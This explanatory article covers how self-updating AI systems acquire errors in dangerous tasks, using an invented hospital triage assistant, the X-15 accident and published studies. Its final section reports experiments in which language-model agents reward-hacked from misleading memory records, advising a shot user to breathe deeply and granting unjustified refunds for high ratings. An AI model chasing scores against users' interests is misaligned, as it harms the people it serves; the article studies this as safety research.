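# How AI systems that learn from experience make mistakes in dangerous tasks, and how the mistakes are caught

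## How a system learns from experience and what makes a task dangerous

Some AI systems change their behaviour by learning from what engineers call *experience*, a record of what the system observed, what it did and what feedback followed. A chess program can learn this way by playing against itself. A software agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using other programs as tools, can write notes on past jobs and consult them before a new one. Some factory controllers adjust themselves as a machine wears, and some hospitals regularly retrain their prediction models on data from recent patients.

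A learning system can acquire new faults from its work, unlike a conventional program, which only repeats the faults it already has until somebody repairs them. The system can learn from a mistake in its record, or from a success that was really luck. These faults do little harm in most applications, but they matter a great deal where one wrong action can injure someone.

### Why developers want such systems

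In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for building AI systems that learn from experience. Both are prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. Today's language models learned mainly from text that people wrote, and Silver and Sutton argue that text good enough to improve a strong model is running out. A system that acts can generate its own data. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more by working against a formal proof checker.

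Silver and Sutton also object to the usual kind of feedback, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it, because the system cannot go beyond what the expert already recognises as good. They would rather use feedback from consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam result. A fixed system can also become poorly suited to its surroundings when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes daily life, whereas a learning one could adapt.

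AlphaProof is a favourable case, though, because a proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is valid, and a failed proof hurts nobody. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this type mastered simulators with clear rewards but did not progress to open-ended real problems. They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone over long periods.

### The learning loop

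Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one turn of the learning loop as a short formula:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The letter θ (theta) stands for the current system, and τ (tau) for the *trajectory*, the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. The feedback on that attempt, r, may come from outside or from the system's own assessment. The function f is whatever procedure turns these into a changed system, θ′. Shao and colleagues, following Gao and colleagues (2025), use this notation for language-model agents, but it fits a learning controller equally well.

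In an invented example, a hospital's telephone advice line uses a triage assistant that asks callers about their symptoms and sorts them as *routine* (an appointment in the next few days) or *urgent* (a nurse takes over the call at once). It keeps notes on past cases and looks up similar ones before it decides. A 58-year-old man calls to say his chest has been tight since an argument at breakfast. The assistant asks two questions and sorts him as routine. This exchange is τ, and the five-star rating he gives the call is r. The assistant then files the note "chest tightness after stress, routine, caller satisfied." The assistant with that note in its files is θ′, and it will handle the next caller with a tight chest.

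Only lasting changes count as updates. As Shivam notes in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, an agent may fail with one approach and switch to another within a task without leaving a record that later tasks can reuse.

The rule θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ) repeats over many calls. Each new trajectory comes from the system that the previous update produced, so early updates shape the evidence for later ones. If the note on the 58-year-old makes the system more likely to mark similar callers as routine, the files will contain more and more chest cases marked routine.

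Shao and colleagues describe the designer's goal as choosing f to maximize total utility over all tasks, where utility is typically a function of the agent's performance. The formula has no separate term for harm. Harm can affect an update only if it appears in τ or r, and a heart attack that another hospital treats three days later may not appear in either.

An update can settle in four places:

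- **The model**, the neural network itself, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Absolute-Zero, one of the methods that Shao and colleagues tested, changes the weights by having one model alternate between setting coding problems and solving them.
- **Memory**, text or data that stays outside the model. SE-Agent, a coding agent, distils strategies from past attempts and supplies them to the model on new tasks.
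- **Tools**, the programs an agent can call. Under a framework named Alita, an agent writes small programs during one task and reuses them in others.
- **The working procedure**, meaning the order of steps and the division of labour between models. AFlow searches through possible procedures, written as code, using feedback from running them.

In the hospital, these could be new weights after retraining on last month's calls, the note about the tight chest, a script that turns symptoms into a risk score, and a revised routine that skips the question about medication because the answer rarely changed anything. A nurse can read the note and delete it, and a programmer can read the script, but nobody can look at the weights and tell how the 58-year-old's call changed them. Shao and colleagues use the term *misevolution* for harmful changes that a system makes to itself, and they found it in all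 four places.

### Reinforcement learning and memory retrieval

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to reach a goal by trial and error. Usually it has a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The system acts and receives a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable and the others less so. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so many algorithms also learn to estimate the future reward from each situation and use the estimate to judge individual actions. The system must also sometimes try actions other than the one it currently rates highest, or it would never discover a better one. This exploration does no harm in a game, but a triage assistant that explored freely would occasionally put a caller with chest pain on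 the routine list.

The software company Cursor already uses a version of this process in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science), describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' sessions. Cursor had trained the model in simulated coding environments, but found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Now it collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and, if the tests go well, releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains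 are modest, and the figures are the company's own. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy, so progress requires large batches of data.

Memory retrieval does not change the model's weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. After a task, the system condenses the trajectory and its feedback into a short entry and stores it. When a new task x arrives, the system searches the store for relevant entries and attaches them, so the model receives [x; E₁, E₂, E₃] instead of x alone. Their main experiments used three entries per step. The model's answer may change because of the added entries.

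The search often works by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then picking the entries whose lists are closest to that of the new case. A false entry can match the new case as closely as a true one, so the search can return either. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that outdated knowledge can stay highly relevant in meaning and often fails without any visible sign.

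Luo and colleagues also sort memory systems by how much they process what they keep. The simplest systems store whole trajectories. Others first criticise or correct each trajectory and store the result. Those that process the most compare many similar trajectories and extract a general rule, or *lesson*, which by definition must be far shorter than the records behind it. For example, a system might reduce four hundred notes on chest tightness to the lesson that chest tightness with recent stress is routine. This lesson is quick to apply, but it omits the callers' ages and whether the pain had spread to an arm.

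Companies now sell this kind of processing. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) describes a service that audits an agent's trajectories and extracts procedures from them. Each procedure has one part on when to use it and another on what to do. When a similar task comes up, the service gives the agent the relevant procedure.

### Learning before and during deployment

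Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust the weights of most language models in large steps before release, and that a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them. Composer is an exception, since its weights change several times a day based on live use.

The same choice applies to memory. Zhao and colleagues distinguish *offline* memory, which developers fill from a fixed set of past tasks and then freeze, from *online* memory, which keeps changing while the agent works. Some products instead update memory at intervals. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes and reorganises the memory. Customers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first.

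Safety tests before launch cover only θ₀. After five thousand calls, with one update per call, the triage assistant answering calls is θ₅₀₀₀, which those tests did not cover. The hospital could freeze the assistant at θ₀, but it may then suit callers less well as their illnesses change.

### What makes a task dangerous

A *dangerous task* is one in which a single wrong action can cause serious or irreversible harm. Engineers call a system "safety-critical" if its failure could kill or seriously injure people, destroy valuable equipment or badly damage the environment. Severe harm can sometimes be reversed. For example, if an agent deletes a company's customer database, the company can restore the data the same day if it has a good backup.

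The time available to correct an error is easier to overlook. Someone can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to correct < time until harm

How dangerous a task is depends partly on the arrangements around the system, which a hospital can adjust without changing the AI. An infusion pump that breaks down doesn't necessarily endanger the patient if it stops and sounds an alarm, because a nurse usually has time to reach the bed. Suppose the 58-year-old is having a heart attack. A nurse who reviews routine decisions within five minutes can ring him back and send an ambulance, but if she reviews them at the end of a shift, the same error may kill him.

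Silver and Sutton suggest, as one of their safety arguments, that developers can often correct a badly chosen reward gradually, by trial and error, as signs of human concern appear. This is plausible for a fitness app, but in a dangerous task such as medical treatment, the first sign of concern may be a death, and the correction helps only later patients.

An *error* is a wrong decision, and *harm* is damage. Either can occur without the other. If the man with the heart attack ignores the assistant and calls an ambulance himself, the assistant's error causes no harm. A caller whose symptoms gave no hint of danger may collapse an hour later, even though the assistant sorted the call as well as anyone could have. A learning system that judges its decisions by outcomes will record a wrong decision as a success if it happens to end well.

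Reliability differs from safety in a similar way. On its page, Microsoft treats reliability as completing tasks consistently, and tracks pass^5, which by the usual convention counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. The company reports an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks with its procedural memory switched on. Consistency is useful, but measuring it reveals little about which failures remain. Two versions of the triage assistant could be equally reliable, each making 20 errors in 1,000 calls. If the first sends 20 people with colds to the nurse, that is tolerable, but it is not tolerable if the second puts 20 people with possible heart attacks on the routine list.

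### Where errors enter the triage assistant's loop

| Step | What happens | How an error can enter | Where someone can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The assistant asks about symptoms | The caller leaves out the symptom that matters | Compulsory questions about danger signs |
| Retrieve | It looks up notes on similar calls | The closest note is false, or concerns a different illness | A display of the notes behind each decision |
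| Act | It sorts the caller | An urgent caller goes on the routine list | A nurse's check while there is still time to ring back |
| Record | It files the exchange | The file ends when the call does | Comparison with later hospital admissions |
| Receive feedback | A rating or an outcome arrives | A satisfied caller counts as a correct decision | Follow-up calls to patients |
| Update | It writes a note or lesson, or developers retrain the model | The lesson drops a detail that mattered | A test that the change must pass before it affects callers |

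The first three checks can still protect the current caller. The last three usually come too late for that, but they can protect later callers from the same mistake.

Existing products have their most developed checks at the update step. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release. Dreaming builds a new memory and leaves the original intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a way to restore earlier versions and a log that shows which session an entry came from. In the hospital, that log would let a nurse trace the line about stress and tight chests back to the calls it came from.

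She could not learn from it how those callers fared. If the hospital hears nothing more from a routine caller, he may have recovered or died at home, and the assistant's files are the same in both cases until someone phones to ask.

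## Events and conditions missing from the system's experience

A system can learn only from events that happened while it was running and that somebody recorded. The hospital's triage assistant may answer thousands of calls before it gets the kind of call that would expose its worst fault. In other cases the event occurs, but a doctor's treatment conceals how dangerous it was. The callers may also change after the assistant has learned from earlier ones.

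### What a clean record can show

Suppose that one call in 10,000 comes from someone whose heart attack causes only an ache in the jaw. If p is the probability of such a call, and the calls are independent of each other, the chance that n calls in a row include none is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1/10,000 and n = 3,000, the chance of encountering at least one such heart attack is 26%, so about three in four assistants would have none to learn from after 3,000 calls. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 calls. Even then, a single example may not help much. If the feedback is as noisy as Cursor's, one odd call in a batch of 10,000 would hardly change a model's weights. A memory system could store the call, but that helps only if the search finds it when another caller reports an aching jaw.

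Usually the hospital has instead seen no failures and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The standard answer is the failure rate p at which n independent trials would have only a 1-in-20 chance of producing no failures, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95% upper bound the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, for samples of more than 30 patients, as a caution whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

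| Clean calls in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in the next 100,000 calls at that rate | Chance of having met a 1-in-10,000 event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 95% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | almost 100% |

At 200 calls a day, the hospital would reach the second row in about two weeks and the last in about four years.

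The 95% upper bound is the pessimistic end of a range, so it makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing this bound out of caution can backfire when it is used in a later decision. Suppose the nurses who now sort the calls make 50 serious errors per 100,000 calls. If the hospital treats the bound as a forecast, it will expect 100 errors per 100,000 from the assistant and keep the nurses. After 3,000 calls without a serious error, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected 33 errors per 100,000. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 17. The paper recommends starting from what is known about the risk and using the whole range of plausible rates. For the hospital, that knowledge would include how similar assistants have done elsewhere.

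A learning system in a hospital breaks several of the rule's conditions. The rule requires a constant failure rate, but if the assistant updates after every call, 3,000 clean calls come from 3,000 slightly different versions, each tested on one call. The rule also requires the hospital to notice every failure. If the hospital learns of only one missed emergency in ten, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean calls rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The bound for all calls can also be too low for the calls that matter most. If one call in 50 concerns chest pain, 3,000 calls include about 60 of them, and if all 60 are clean, the bound on the failure rate for chest-pain calls is 5%.

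Makers of conventional software can sometimes supplement statistical evidence by arguing from a program's specification and design that it may contain no faults at all. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider this argument unavailable for learned models, because these models lack such specifications and testers easily find failures in them. Safety claims about learned models therefore depend much more on statistical evidence.

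### Outcomes hidden by treatment

More data doesn't help if the people around the system keep preventing the outcome it needs to learn about. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

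The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death matched the data. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

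The hospital needed to know how likely asthmatic patients were to die without a hospital bed, but the data covered only patients who had received the usual treatment. With invented numbers, if 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die after intensive care and 30 in 100 would die at home, the records contain only the 5% death rate. Records from another ten thousand patients who received the same care would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not help estimate the 30%.

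An ordinary accuracy test cannot reveal this error, because the test patients also received the usual care. A model that rates asthmatic patients as low-risk scores better on such a test than one that rates them correctly for the decision at hand. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived.)

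The project's researchers knew how to repair the asthma error in a neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They still chose not to use the networks on real patients, because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

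Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a type of model that draws a separate, readable graph for each factor, and it reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as less likely to die, and the researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was the cause here too. This is plausible, but the data alone could not settle it, so someone with medical knowledge had to look at the graph and question it.

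The advice line's records would hide danger in a similar way. Callers whose pain has spread to an arm go to a nurse, who sends an ambulance, and most of them survive. If the assistant learns from survival, it may associate arm pain with good results. If the assistant puts a caller with a heart attack on the routine list and a nurse notices and calls back in time, the hospital's file will show that the patient survived, and the assistant's mistake will look harmless. The hospital would have to record the nurse's intervention as a separate event.

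Randomly withholding treatment would provide the missing data on how untreated patients fare, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical. A model that helps decide who gets treated also changes the records used to train later models.

### When conditions change

Even a system that has learned its data correctly can fail when conditions change. Engineers call a difference between the conditions a system learned from and those in which it now acts a *distribution shift*. Bensalem and colleagues give a definition of the failure rate that makes its effect easy to calculate:

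failure rate = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × O(x)

Here x is a possible input, N(x) is the model's answer and f(x) is the correct one. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. O(x) is the probability that x comes up in use, which engineers call the *operational profile*. The sum is the chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand, which also appears in IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

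Suppose the assistant wrongly sorts 5% of callers over 80 and 0.1% of everyone else. When callers over 80 make up 1% of callers, the assistant makes about 149 errors in 100,000 calls. Then a local clinic for older people closes, and their share rises to 20%. The assistant now makes about 1,080 errors in 100,000 calls, about seven times as many, although the assistant itself hasn't changed. The earlier bound from the rule of three no longer applies because it was calculated for the old mix of callers.

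A shift can also change the right answer. During an outbreak of a new virus, mild breathlessness that used to be routine may require urgent help, so f changes while the callers' words stay the same. The most difficult shifts bring inputs that the system has never received before, so its error rate on them is unknown.

Such a case could arise with the pneumonia data. According to Caruana and colleagues, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. If a hospital bought monitors that entered every patient's actual heart rate, the model would start receiving values such as 75, for which it had no data. Better record-keeping would have caused the shift, even though the patients were no different.

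Some systems keep learning during use partly so that they can adapt to new conditions, but they can adapt only after receiving feedback from those conditions. If a hospital's AI assistant takes 200 calls a day and patient outcomes are reported a month later, it will handle about 6,000 calls under the new conditions before the first outcomes arrive. Monitoring the mix of callers may reveal the change sooner, but it can't provide the correct answers.

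### Small mistakes in long tasks

A system can also cause its own distribution shift within a single task. This is a particular problem in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. A good expert rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it.

Suppose the assistant learned to question callers by imitating transcripts of experienced nurses. A caller says that his chest feels tight, but the speech software transcribes "tight" as "tired", and the assistant asks how he has been sleeping. No nurse would have responded to a tight chest with that question, so the transcripts offer little guidance on what to ask after he answers, and the assistant becomes more likely to ask another poor question.

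Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, two robotics researchers, worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε (epsilon) be the learner's average chance of a mistake at each step *in the situations that the expert visits*. Each step costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, a mistake at any step takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong as well. A mistake at the first step can then cost T, one at the second step T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most about

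ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is no more than T²ε. The bound therefore grows with the square of the task's length. With 20 questions and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 4, so the bound allows for four bad questions per call, whereas 20 separate decisions with the same error rate would produce an average of only 0.2.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner carries out the task itself, and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the action she would have taken. The learner trains on these corrections together with the original examples, then tries again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

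When the expert can easily repair a mistake, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. A nurse who takes over after the assistant asks a pointless question about sleep can still ask about the chest, so u is about 1. If the assistant has ended the call and the caller has collapsed, she can't repair the mistake. When errors are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. The better bound therefore depends on the expert being able to repair mistakes easily, which is often not possible in dangerous tasks.

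Both results also concern worst cases and expected totals. A learner that copies a stable process may recover from its mistakes on its own and do far better than T²ε. But because the loss is capped at 1 per step, a fatal question counts as no worse than a useless one. The method also requires the learner to reach bad situations before anyone can correct it there, which is harmless in a simulated interview but could harm a real patient.

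### The X-15 accident

In an adaptive controller, a fault of this kind can develop within seconds. On 15 November 1967, the third of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft broke up while re-entering the atmosphere, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, called it the first and only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system had lost its crew.

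A flight controller counters an unwanted rotation by moving the control surfaces on the tail, and its *gain* determines how far they move in response. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain would make the aircraft unstable in dense air. The pilot could select the gain on two of the three X-15s, while the third had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The experience it used to update the gain consisted of the last few moments of oscillation.

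The adaptive controller, which set its gain using a vibration signal, usually worked well. NASA rated the aircraft that had it above the other two for flights out of the atmosphere, partly because it damped unwanted motion earlier in the descent. But electrical noise could drive the gain too low. Very large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillations, and the controller then raised the gain beyond the safe value. On two flights, the excessive gain made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and the pitch demand had used up all their movement.

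**An electrical fault** was the first thing to go wrong on the day of the accident. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The motor drove a probe that had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to the flight. The data radioed to the ground became erratic, and the pilot, Adams, reported two warning lights. He then lost the automatic damping in pitch and roll, while the flight controller on the ground kept telling him that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance, and that the flight could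 very likely have recovered if the ground team had aborted it.

The role of the pilot, Adams, is harder to establish. The nose drifted to the right, and *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1992) recounts that the aircraft re-entered the atmosphere sideways and went into a spin. According to NASA, the accident board blamed a combination of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues treat the vertigo as speculation, and found no evidence that it affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They give more weight to the display, a single instrument with two modes. When Adams took manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, he acted as if the display were in its other mode. Orr, Statler and Barshi also argue that the failures of power, control and instruments substantially affected his decisions, which makes it doubtful that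 human error can be cleanly separated from technical error.

The MH-96 adaptive controller did its worst damage after the spin. Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01, and by 10:34:30 the aircraft had come out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the controller began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations, and think Adams would probably have prevented them if he had switched off the controller when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. NASA emphasises the loss of damping and control, which let the motions left over from the spin continue until they exceeded the strength of the airframe. In both accounts, the electrical fault and the confusion in the cockpit help to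 explain the spin, and the controller explains the break-up. Nobody can know whether Adams would otherwise have recovered from the dive and landed safely.

The MH-96 had made 64 earlier flights without the loss of an aircraft. If those flights had been independent and alike, a loss rate of up to about 5% per flight would still have been consistent with that record, by the rule of three. The engineers had better evidence than the flight count because they knew the controller tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain. Near misses like the two uncontrolled rolls can show how a disaster would happen long before there are enough flights to estimate how often one would. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* later described an alternative controller that accounts for the limits on the control surfaces' movement and varies its gains with flight conditions.

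### Trying actions whose effects are unknown

A system might encounter important cases missing from its experience through the exploration that reinforcement learning already requires, but in a dangerous task, some of those trials are unacceptable. Designers who had the triage assistant pick a category at random in 1% of calls would be accepting some errors in advance. Among 100,000 calls, including 2,000 real emergencies, the assistant would categorize about 20 emergencies at random and put about 10 of them on the routine list.

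Researchers often express the problem as a constrained objective. The system should choose a policy π that will

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward over a task, C is the total cost of harmful events, d is the limit on that cost, and E means the average over many attempts. Separating C from R is already an improvement on a single score, because a large reward can no longer buy extra harm beyond the limit.

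A limit on the average penalty still permits disasters. Suppose wasting a minute of a nurse's time carries a penalty of 0.1, causing a death carries a penalty of 1,000, and the limit, d, is an average of 0.1 per call. An assistant that wastes one minute on every call meets this limit, but so does one that wastes no time and causes one death in 10,000 calls, since 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1. Lowering d makes deaths rarer without forbidding any particular one. Designers can instead limit the probability of a death directly, but any limit above zero still allows some. An absolute ban requires them to know in advance which actions could kill, because a filter can't block actions they haven't thought of.

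The system also has to estimate E[C], and rare disasters make that estimate unreliable. After 3,000 calls without a death, the observed average cost of deaths is zero. By the rule of three, the death rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean an average cost of 1, ten times the limit. The hospital would need about 30,000 calls without a death to bring the upper bound on the average cost down to the limit of 0.1. A constraint on the finished policy also does not limit harm during learning, unless the designers apply it to that period too.

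One alternative is to run the dangerous trials in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, but the results are only as good as the simulator. X-15 pilots practised each flight for 10 to 20 hours in a simulator. Dana reports that early simulations, based on wind-tunnel data, indicated that the aircraft would be flyable with its lower rudder fitted and its roll damper off. In flight, it rolled and yawed with growing force, and the engineers had to correct the simulator with data from real flights.

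The X-15 team also explored in small steps, typically raising the top speed by about half a Mach number at a time during the original programme. Dana credits this with making the heat damage easy to handle. A much larger step followed in October 1967, when another X-15, newly covered in a heat-protective coating, went from a check flight at Mach 4.94 to Mach 6.70. Hot air in the wake of a dummy engine burned through parts of the lower fin, and that aircraft never flew again. Small steps work when damage grows gradually and engineers inspect it before going further, as they can with buckled metal. But a triage assistant that becomes slightly more likely to classify chest pain as routine may show no sign of trouble until a patient dies.

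People can also stop a bad trial before it does harm and let the system learn from the interruption. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) tested this on robots in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. They object to methods that need real failures for training, because a failure while the robot is in use can be catastrophic. Instead, a person can take over when the robot seems about to go wrong, and the system treats the moments just before the takeover as examples of failure. It uses these examples to predict trouble and ask for help, and retrains after each round on all the data collected so far.

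The researchers compared the new method with an earlier one, ThriftyDAgger, keeping the number of human interventions equal. When a real robot packed coffee pods, the robot and its human helper succeeded in 92.5% of attempts by the third round, against 57.5% with the earlier method. In a gear-assembly task, the figures were 82.9% and 70.0%. The first round of the new method used full human monitoring. These are large improvements, but the robot and its helper still failed in about one of every 13 attempts at the coffee-pod task.

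The training labels also depend on what the supervisor notices. If a nurse takes over a call that would have ended well, the call is wrongly labelled as a failure, and nobody can find out because she took over. If she fails to recognise a heart attack and lets the call continue, it is labelled as normal operation.

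## Learning from a faulty measure of success

A system can have plenty of experience with every kind of case and still learn the wrong behaviour if its *score*, the signal used to measure its success, is wrong. The score is usually a substitute for something harder to measure. The hospital wants callers to get the right care, but a rating at the end of the call is easier to collect. When good care and high ratings require different responses, the triage assistant learns to get high ratings, and more calls only make it better at getting them.

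### When the wrong action scores best

Suppose 100 people call the advice line. Of these, 98 have minor complaints and 2 need urgent help, but the assistant can't tell the two groups apart, so it must either reassure everyone or refer everyone to a nurse. Callers with minor complaints rate reassurance at 1, and urgent callers rate it at 0. Everyone rates a referral at 0.9, because waiting for the nurse is a small nuisance. The average rating for reassurance is

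(98 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 100 = 0.98

Referral averages 0.90, so a learning algorithm that works perfectly will choose reassurance and miss both emergencies. If the hospital instead counts each missed emergency as −100, reassurance averages

(98 × 1 + 2 × (−100)) / 100 = −1.02

and referral wins easily. The hospital doesn't have to settle on exactly −100, since any value below −4 would reverse the choice.

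| Policy | Average rating | Average with −100 for each missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure everyone | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| Refer everyone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refer only the two urgent callers | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The last row shows that the ratings would do no damage if the assistant could recognise every emergency, but it is unsure about some callers. If the probability that a caller has an emergency is q, reassurance earns 1 − q on average under the ratings and 1 − 101q under the hospital's corrected score. A referral earns 0.9 under both, so it beats reassurance when q exceeds 10% under the ratings and about 1 in 1,000 under the corrected score. An assistant that learned from the ratings would therefore reassure a caller even if it correctly put the chance of a heart attack at 1 in 20.

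Real ratings could be more misleading than these. An urgent caller gives a 0 only if he already knows the advice was bad, and the 58-year-old with the tight chest gave his call five stars. If both urgent callers did the same, reassurance would average 1.00, and no one could tell from the ratings that there had been any emergencies.

### Misleading records in an agent's memory

Shao and colleagues tested whether language models would follow such a score when it was presented as notes on past interactions. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a new request and a memory of six earlier interactions, three marked as successes and three as failures. The memory recorded the action taken in each interaction and the feedback on it. They inserted these records into the model's instructions using a template from AgentNet, an existing agent system with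 a memory.

The researchers ran the cases three times on seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In more than 60% of cases, the models chose an action that had scored well in the past but went against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. In one medical case, reassuring replies had scored well in the records, and Gemini told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the models made an unsafe choice.

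This is a form of *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The models evidently had the knowledge to answer well, since they did so when they had no records to follow.

Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, so the 60% figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading history and is little guide to how often a working agent would accumulate one. The instructions also encouraged the models to seek high scores. In the service cases, these defined a successful interaction as one with a customer satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had succeeded before, so a model that issued an unjustified refund was arguably following its instructions.

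The zero rate without memory may also be slightly too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judge assessed the answers, and Gemini's instructions were to check whether the memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. An agent with no memory could hardly fail that test as worded. Still, an agent without such records probably would not have told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent built up its own history. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played customers with complaints or questions about company policy, and another played the service agent. An evaluator scored each reply and commented on it, and the service agent stored the result in its memory. Every 10 rounds, the researchers gave the agent 10 test requests and counted the unsafe answers.

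The agent's behaviour was stable for most of the first 60 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings and increasingly issued them regardless of what the customer had asked for.

One lucky refund is a plausible cause, because a memory system can retrieve a single striking success repeatedly. But the logs only record the order of events. Deleting that refund and rerunning the simulation would be a better test. The measurement was also coarse, since there were only 10 test answers and each accounted for 10 percentage points of the unsafe rate.

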